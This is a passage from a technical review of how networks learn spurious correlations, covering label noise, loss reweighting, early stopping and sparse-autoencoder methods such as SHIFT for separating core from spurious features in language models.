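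In practice, measurements of c and s are noisy, which gives correlation a second effect that more data cannot remove. When the reading of the bird is noisy, a correlated background helps reduce the uncertainty about it. With perpendicular directions, a noise variance of 0.1 and r = 0.9, the lowest-error responses to c and s are 0.73 and 0.23, the same as for an overlap of 0.9 on balanced data.

The two problems also compound each other. When both are present, the signal variances change from 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ to (1 + ρ)(1 + r) and (1 − ρ)(1 − r). With an overlap of 0.6 and r = 0.9, the responses are 0.63 and 0.34. Balancing the data improves them substantially, to 0.87 and 0.07, even though it leaves the overlap in place.

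*NeuronTune* gives a related formula for features with separate coordinates. After last-layer retraining on data with agreement p, the weight left on the spurious feature is

(2p − 1) η_core²/(η_core² + η_spu²)

Here η_core² is the variance of the label around the value predicted from the core feature, and η_spu² is the variance of the noise in the spurious feature. With equal noise and 95% agreement, the remaining weight is 0.45. This weight is zero on balanced data because the model has no overlap.

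### Label noise can keep the core feature from being learned

The calculations so far take the representation as given. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that the same two kinds of noise also influence which features the network learns. They define "core noise" as randomness in the label given the core feature, such as labeling mistakes, and "spurious noise" as randomness in the link between the label and the spurious feature. Ordinary Waterbirds has 0% core noise and 5% spurious noise, so the bird is the more reliable predictor.

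They analyse a two-layer linear network. The label is y = x₁β + core noise, where x₁ contains the core features. In training, the spurious features are x₂ = yγ + spurious noise, while in testing they are noise alone. The lowest training loss divides the weight between the two predictors, and the share on the core feature is

a = η_spu²/(η_core² + η_spu²)

Suppose the network learns only this one mixture. Retraining the output layer can then rescale the mixture but cannot take it apart. Restoring the core feature to full strength means dividing by a, which also enlarges the useless spurious part. On test data, the expected squared error becomes

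η_core²(1 + η_core²/η_spu²)

The core noise η_core² would remain even with a perfect representation, so it is the minimum error. If the core noise has a quarter of the variance of the spurious noise, the error is 1.25 times this minimum. If the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise, only 20% of the weight goes to the core feature and the error is five times the minimum, unless the output layer responds more weakly to the core feature.

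Ye and colleagues prove that when core noise is smaller than spurious noise, the same expression, plus a term that shrinks with training time, bounds the error in networks with more features. When core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound on the error that can be far above the minimum. Both theorems assume unlimited training data.

A test of the theory flipped labels in Dominoes, Waterbirds and CelebA and compared networks before and after training on the correlated data. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and both versions received a new output layer. On Dominoes, training on the correlated data raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points when core noise was smaller than spurious noise, and lowered it by up to 12 points when core noise was larger.

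Waterbirds followed the same pattern. Training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points without core noise but lowered it at 6% core noise, and at 10% the drop was 5.5 points. The CelebA results fit less well, since training still helped slightly at 10% core noise even though spurious noise was only 6%. The theory predicts the direction of the change better than the point at which training becomes harmful.

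### Freezing features before training

Their remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps the labels from influencing some of the pretrained features. It first applies principal component analysis to a pretrained network's representations of the training images and freezes the resulting features, which by default make up a quarter of the total. It then trains a second copy of the network, which supplies the remaining features, and an output layer that uses both sets. Finally, the user retrains the output layer on balanced held-out data.

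The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after this last step. Ye and colleagues define groups by background alone because flipped labels would put images in the wrong group. These figures are therefore not comparable with those for the usual four groups.

| Core noise | Standard training | Freeze then Train | Frozen features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
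| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

Freeze then Train avoids most of the damage from core noise, but the frozen features alone do slightly better at 6% and 10% noise and equally well at 8%. The benefit on Waterbirds therefore comes mainly from keeping the features learned in ImageNet pretraining. The method's theoretical guarantee also depends on the core feature lying among the directions of highest variance, where principal component analysis can find it without labels. The method helps little when pretraining has not captured the core feature.

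Training with a robust objective afterwards may not help either. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a two-layer network whose core feature agrees with the label in 75% of examples, while the spurious feature agrees in 90% in one environment and 80% in another. Standard training learns both features, but the spurious one grows faster at every step. If training then switches to a practical version of invariant risk minimisation, the core feature grows and the spurious one shrinks. The same method learns almost nothing if it is used from the start with a strong penalty. Its success depends on how well the earlier training learned the core feature.

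### Why example weights lose their effect

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a chosen factor. In Waterbirds, a factor of 19 would give the 5% of images whose background doesn't match the bird the same total weight as the other 95%. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that such weights affect a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades as training continues if the network can classify every training example correctly.

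The logistic loss shows why. For an example that the network classifies confidently, the loss is close to e^(−z), where z is the score in favour of the correct class. Multiplying by 19 gives

19e^(−z) = e^(−(z − 2.94))

The weight therefore acts like subtracting 2.94 from the example's score. This is a large correction when scores are around 3. But a network that fits every example can keep reducing the loss by enlarging all its scores, and subtracting 2.94 hardly matters once they reach 100.

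For a linear output layer, gradient descent on such data approaches the max-margin solution, which minimises ‖w‖² subject to

y_i(w·h_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The example weights do not appear in this problem. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) developed the theory behind this result for gradient descent. Discarding examples, by contrast, removes constraints and can change the solution. Last-layer retraining can therefore benefit from a balanced subset even when the output layer fits every example in it.

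An ℓ2 penalty on the network's weights keeps the scores from growing without limit, so the deduction continues to matter. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty restored part of the effect of the example weights, as did batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the penalty then determines how much the example weights count, and that there is no clear way to choose it.

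Another option is to change the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the network converts them into probabilities. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) calls this importance tempering. If the temperature differs between groups, the required scores change in proportion to it, so its effect need not fade as the scores grow.

### Stopping early

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) examined the period before the loss weights lose their effect in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network had learned to tell the two common classes apart by step 40 and to separate common from rare classes by step 150. It could tell the rare classes apart only at step 183. With loss weights inversely proportional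 to class size, training accuracy had improved for both common and rare classes by step 70.

Their explanation uses a model in which each example's representation is a set of freely adjustable numbers and the loss is the squared error. If each common class has R times as many examples as each rare one, the model takes about √R times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart as it does the common ones (3.2 times as long for R = 10). Weighting each rare example √R times as much as each common one makes the model learn both distinctions equally fast. With or without this weighting, the model eventually fits every label exactly, so the errors are all zero and the weights no longer have any effect.

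This supports early stopping, but the experiment concerns rare classes, not rare combinations of label and background. Applying early stopping to spurious correlations also requires a way to decide when to stop. The natural criterion is worst-group accuracy on held-out data, and measuring it requires labels for the spurious attribute.

### Example weights in last-layer retraining

Example weights can work better when only the output layer is trainable, since a layer with fewer weights than examples often can't fit them all. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for this case. They assume two classes with Gaussian representations, squared loss and no penalty. Let π be the share of the rare class, R the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ the number of activations divided by the number of examples. The weight on each rare example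 that equalises the error of the two classes is

R + (R − 1) δ/(2π − δ)

The weight is usually set to R alone, which is correct only when examples far outnumber activations. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, R is 4 but the formula gives 7. In experiments with ResNet-34 on CelebA and CIFAR-10 photographs, rare classes also needed more weight when the retraining set was smaller.

The formula requires δ < 2π, so the rare class must have more examples than half the number of activations. Otherwise, no finite weight equalises the errors in this model. A ResNet-50 with 2,048 activations would need more than 1,024 rare-class examples. Waterbirds experiments succeed with far fewer, about 500 balanced images in total, but they use an ℓ1 penalty. Stromberg and colleagues also replace the number of activations with a smaller effective dimension when they apply the formula to real images.

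Within the range where it works, weighting makes better use of the data than discarding examples. In the case above, where the class means are two standard deviations from their midpoint, the formulas of Stromberg and colleagues give a worst-class error of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% after cutting the common class to the size of the rare one.

A rough calculation for the four Waterbirds groups supports the same conclusion. Giving each group equal total weight makes the 4,795 training images equivalent to about 652 equally weighted ones, while cutting every group down to 56 images leaves 224. However, the theorem covers class weights, and Stromberg and colleagues say only that their framework can extend to groups.

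### Mislabelled examples

Methods that choose example weights without group labels usually give more weight to examples the network gets wrong. A mislabelled image also looks like a mistake, so these methods can give it as much weight as a correctly labelled waterbird on land. At 10% core noise on Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues measured 78.6% worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice and 87.6% for standard training, even though both had a new output layer.

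CVaR-DRO, which concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, scored 77.8% at 6%, 8% and 10% core noise, both on average and in the worst group. Landbirds make up about 77% of the training images, so these identical figures suggest that the classifier predicted "landbird" for every image.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) proposes weights intended to handle both problems. It scores each example by solving an optimal transport problem, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, and takes the class labels into account. An example with score f_i and starting weight w_i⁰ then receives a weight proportional to

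w_i⁰ e^(−f_i/τ)

A small τ concentrates the weight on the examples with the lowest scores, and a large τ keeps the weights close to their starting values. The weights are then used in standard training, so if the network can fit every example, their effect should still fade gradually unless a penalty or early stopping preserves it.

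## Can the components be found without labels in language models?

Most of the repairs described so far depend on group labels, balanced data or the network's own mistakes. For language models, which predict the next word of a text, researchers have developed methods that need none of these. These methods look for structure in the activations alone, in the hope that each part they find corresponds to one recognisable feature. They cannot determine which part is core, because that depends on the task. A person can judge that afterwards, but only if core and spurious features end up in different parts.

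### More features than dimensions

A language model has to represent a very large number of features, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this research, write the activations as

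h = Σ f_i w_i

where f_i is the value of feature i and w_i is its direction. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. Beyond that number some directions must overlap, and a measurement along one direction picks up part of the others, which is called interference.

Superposition rules out a complete version of the second view. More than m directions in m dimensions cannot be linearly independent, so no matrix can recover every feature for every combination of values. A linear map may still separate one core feature from one spurious feature, but some of the noise will leak into both. Recovering all the features requires a nonlinear decoder and inputs in which most features are absent.

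For example, a single dimension can store two features as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is usually zero and otherwise positive. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, unless both features are present. As the features become rarer, the share of their variance that this decoder leaves unexplained shrinks towards zero, while any linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained. But if both features equal 1, h is zero and both are lost. This arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together, unlike a core feature and its spurious companion, which usually occur together.

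### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. Its encoder turns h into a long list of numbers a, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds h from them:

a = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b

In the simplest version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ a_i

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The second term penalises active latents, so the autoencoder reconstructs each input from only a few of them. Newer versions replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. The average number of latents active on each token (a word or part of a word) is called L0.

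The method assumes that features add, that few are present at once, and that the explanation with the fewest active latents is the right one. The last assumption can fail when features are correlated. If two features nearly always appear together, using one latent for the pair requires fewer active latents than using one for each.

### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

The strongest positive result comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

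Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT, first estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if each latent were set to zero, and keeps the latents with the largest effects. This left 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. They then inspected the texts that most activated each latent and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents to be irrelevant to profession, many because they promoted language associated with women, and set those to zero. As an optional last step, they refitted the classifier on the same biased training set.

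In the table, "gender" is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender scores 50%.

| Method | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
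| Random latents deleted | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

Because the four test groups are equally large, these figures imply that the original Pythia classifier was right about 99% of the time when gender matched the training pattern and about 25% of the time when it did not. After SHIFT and a refit, these accuracies were 95% and 91%.

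The refit raised worst-group accuracy by 43 points on Gemma, compared with 13 on Pythia. Before the refit, the Gemma classifier's predictions barely depended on gender, yet it classified only half of one group correctly. Deleting latents that are often active can shift every score in the same direction, and the old output layer does not correct for that shift. This would explain why refitting helped so much on Gemma, though Marks and colleagues do not test the explanation.

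The concept bottleneck, a rival method, gives the classifier only scores for how closely each representation matches each concept in a list. On Gemma, it beat SHIFT by 37 points before SHIFT's classifier was refitted and lost by 6 points afterward. The second comparison is fairer because the concept bottleneck also fits a classifier to its restricted input.

Marks and colleagues also deleted neurons instead of latents. They found almost no neurons interpretable, so they used the balanced labels to select those with the most influence on gender predictions. Worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5% on Pythia and fell to 5.6% on Gemma, because the same neurons also helped to identify the profession. Deleting latents selected with the same labels gave 62.9% on Pythia and 56.7% on Gemma. This is good evidence for the second view, that the two features share neurons but have directions an autoencoder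 can separate.

The experiment was easier than a typical repair in two ways. First, Marks and colleagues judged the latents themselves, and they already knew that gender was the spurious feature because they had built the dataset that way. They present SHIFT as a method for finding unintended features that nobody has identified in advance, but this experiment does not test that. Second, they used general-purpose autoencoders not fitted to the biographies. Ordinary text mentions many female professors and male nurses, so training on it favors separate latents for gender and profession. An autoencoder fitted only to the biased biographies would have had no such examples.

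An autoencoder also leaves part of each activation unexplained, and a person cannot inspect that part. In an earlier version of their paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) put this part at 1–15% of the variance for Pythia.

### Which of two correlated features the classifier learns

In the biased biographies, profession and gender predict the label equally well, so the data do not explain why the original classifier mostly followed gender. The geometry of the activations may explain it. Let an activation be h = cu + sv, where c is +1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and s is +1 for women and −1 for men. The vectors u and v can have any lengths and any angle between them.

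The training set contains only female nurses, at u + v, and male professors, at −(u + v). A linear classifier with a strong penalty on its weights points roughly along the difference between the two class averages, which is the direction u + v. A male nurse has the representation u − v, so his score is

(u − v)·(u + v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖²

The overlap cancels out, so the classifier follows whichever feature moves the activations further. We can call ‖u‖² and ‖v‖² the strengths of the two features. If v is 1.5 times as long as u, the score is −1.25‖u‖² and the classifier labels the male nurse a professor.

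When the classifier was refit after SHIFT, gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training data, but the classifier learned profession. Gender must therefore have become weaker than profession in the edited activations, though it may not have disappeared. A classifier trained to predict gender from those activations might still succeed.

The calculation assumes that the activations are frozen and that the features add. Fine-tuning the whole model on the biased data would change u and v, so the model may not end up using the feature that was stronger at the start.

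### A low limit on latents merges correlated features

SHIFT requires separate latents for core and spurious features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that a sparse autoencoder merges correlated features if its L0 is too low, even when their true directions are orthogonal.

Suppose that two features each appear in 10% of texts, that their directions are orthogonal and have length one, and that the autoencoder may use only one latent per text. It can keep a separate latent for each feature, or replace the first feature's latent with one for the pair. When both features are present, separate latents leave one out, for a squared error of 1. The merged latent makes no error on the pair, but has a squared error of 0.5 when the first feature appears alone.

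| | Both present | Each alone | Average error, separate latents | Average error, merged latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 1% | 9% | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Correlated features | 9% | 1% | 0.090 | 0.005 |

When the features are independent, separate latents have the lower error. When they are correlated, the merged latent reduces the error by a factor of 18, so training favours the wrong answer. (The two features agree, counting joint absence, in 82% of texts in the first case and 98% in the second.)

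Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations with five orthogonal features, two of them present on average. The first feature was correlated with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder recovered all five directions. With L0 set to 1.8, it added part of the first feature's direction to each of the other four latents, even though it had started from the correct solution. When the correlation was negative, it subtracted that direction instead.

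In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, they set L0 to 5. The trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true directions. They prove that whenever L0 is below the true number of features present, the correct solution is not even a local minimum of the expected error. A researcher who compares autoencoders by reconstruction error at the same L0 may therefore reject the correct one.

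At the right L0, the same autoencoders recovered correlated features exactly, so correlation alone does not make the method fail. But nobody knows the right L0 for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average overlap between the latents' directions, which should rise when latents contain parts of the same features. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best at an L0 near 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

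The measure is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents appeared to activate too often and others too rarely, so a single L0 may not suit every feature.

Someone using SHIFT has no good way to handle a merged latent. For example, deleting a latent for "female nurse" removes evidence of the profession, but keeping it leaves the classifier relying on gender.

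### Absorption

A latent can also fail to respond to some inputs that contain its feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One latent responded to most words that start with S but not to "short". A different latent, specific to "short", carried the information about the first letter instead.

They call this absorption, and it occurs when one feature always implies another. For example, every occurrence of "short" is a word that starts with S. An autoencoder can represent the word with two active latents, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". It can also add the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and leave the "starts with S" latent inactive. The second option reconstructs the activation equally well with one fewer active latent. If the two directions are orthogonal with length one, it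 also lowers the sum in the penalty from 2 to about 1.41.

The latent for "short" overlapped with the "starts with S" direction by only 0.12, about a fifth as much as the general latent did. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from this latent, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect.

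They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. No autoencoder had a latent that identified first letters as well as a linear classifier did. The latents that did this best came from autoencoders with an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, below the value of about 200 that the 2026 experiments favour, so the best L0 may depend on the feature.

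In SHIFT, absorption could leave part of a spurious feature in the model. If a latent for "actress" has absorbed the direction for "female", deleting the general latent for "female" does not remove gender from the model's representations of texts about actresses. A person who inspected only the general latent would have no reason to suspect this.

One-sided correlations also occur in images. In the skin-lesion collection described earlier, every lesion with a coloured patch was benign. If a network represented both features, an autoencoder fitted to those images could add the direction for "benign" to its latent for the patch. Deleting the patch latent would then also remove evidence that the lesion was benign.

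### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

Researchers often count a feature as recovered if the direction of some latent closely matches it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether such latents also have the expected causal effect. He trained a small network to represent 32 artificial features in eight dimensions. The network kept 22 features and dropped the ten least important.

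In a poorly trained autoencoder, latents matched all 22 directions with a cosine of at least 0.90, but 17 of these latents were inactive whenever their feature was present, so deleting them had no effect. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 were inactive when their feature was present. Some inactive latents matched their feature almost perfectly because the decoder sets a latent's direction, while the encoder determines when it is active.

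Part of the problem is how researchers match latents to features. The usual measure ignores the sign of the cosine, so a latent that points in the opposite direction from a feature counts as a match. If two features have opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example above, one latent can match both but respond to only one. Bal found five such pairs in which a latent could be used to add a feature to the activations, but deleting the latent had no effect on that feature.

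He also examined a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using 83 concepts. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of those seven latents was causally inactive. Seven is too few to estimate how often matching latents are inactive. The low number of matches also suggests that an autoencoder may lack a latent for a particular spurious feature, though it may partly reflect the choice of concepts. These results come from a single-author preprint.

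SHIFT avoids this particular problem because it selects latents by their estimated effect on the classifier. Evaluations that don't test for such an effect are less reliable. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common measures, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

### When overlap helps the network

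The autoencoder tests above mostly assume orthogonal or nearly orthogonal directions. A network trained on correlated features may have a reason to make them overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with small autoencoders that compress lists of the words in passages from Wikipedia. The features are 10,000 common words, each present or absent, so the true features and their correlations are known. The network reconstructs each one as

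f̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ (w_i·w_j) f_j + b_i)

where the sum runs over the other words. Earlier theory treated this sum as noise for the ReLU to filter out. But if "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, giving them overlapping directions lets each word provide evidence for the other.

In an extreme example, the network explained more than half of the variance in the presence of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames in ordinary passages, but it could hardly reconstruct any of these words when it appeared alone. Other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it, so the network had learned to recognise the word largely from correlated words.

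Overlap also allows smaller weights. Giving each of d words its own direction of length one requires a total squared weight of about d, while projecting all the words onto m shared dimensions requires only m. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between related words was more common in networks with few dimensions or with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is standard in training language models.

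They call a feature linearly recoverable if a linear decoder explains nearly all of its variance in the data. A feature can meet this definition without being represented separately from the features it correlates with. Suppose c and s are each +1 or −1, agree in 95% of examples, and are represented only by their sum, c + s. Half of that sum explains 95% of the variance in c and 95% of the variance in s. On balanced data, where c and s agree in half of the examples, it explains only 50% of the variance in each.

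These results suggest that training can turn correlation into overlap, which supports the third view. Overlap also makes the spurious part harder to remove, because cancelling an overlapping direction amplifies noise. However, the evidence comes from word lists, which Prieto and colleagues acknowledge do not capture the full richness of a language model's representations.

Features that are rarer in training may also overlap more with others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. They trained a toy language model to represent 12 features in four dimensions. One group of features had high entanglement when it was rare in the training data, but its entanglement fell towards the average for the other features as the researchers added more examples of that group.

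Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, with and without text from the forum 4chan. Linear classifiers detected toxic language slightly better in the version trained on more of it. They conclude that the result from the toy model extends to this model, but classifier accuracy measures how well a feature can be decoded, not how much its direction overlaps with those of other features.

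### Splitting activations into independent subspaces

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find individual directions, but a feature may occupy several dimensions. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) divide the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces. They expect each subspace to hold a group of mutually exclusive features, such as the possible identities of the previous word.

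Their method rotates the activations with an orthogonal matrix R and cuts the result into blocks. For each input and each block, it finds the most similar value of that block among the other inputs. Training adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n dist(ĥ_n^(s), ĥ_n*^(s))

where ĥ_n^(s) is block s of the rotated activations for input n, and n* is its nearest neighbour in that block. If a block contains one group of features, its values lie along a few lines and have close neighbours. If it mixes groups, the values spread out. The method also measures the mutual information between blocks, which is how much one reveals about another, and merges blocks that share too much.

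In a toy model with two independent groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly. On GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn used five tests based on computations that earlier researchers had traced. They replaced one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effects were, from 0 for evenly spread to near 1 for concentrated in one subspace. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five alternatives, though it did not score highest on every measure. They also report that in a model with two billion parameters, separate subspaces controlled the use of facts from the prompt and facts learned in training.

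As with the correlated factors described earlier, a search for independent parts can end up mixing core and spurious features. Let c and s occupy orthogonal directions and agree in a share p of examples, with each value equally common. Their mutual information in bits is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The mutual information between c + s and c − s is H(p). At 95% agreement, the true features, c and s, share 0.71 bits, while their sum and difference share only 0.29. A method that makes its subspaces as independent as possible would therefore return the sum and difference. Below about 89% agreement, the true features are the more independent pair, but they still share information unless p is 50%, so the method might merge them into one block.

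Huang and Hahn's training objective only approximates independence, and they did not test it on spurious correlations. If it works as intended, it could separate the two features in balanced data, but balancing the data requires the labels that the method is meant to do without.
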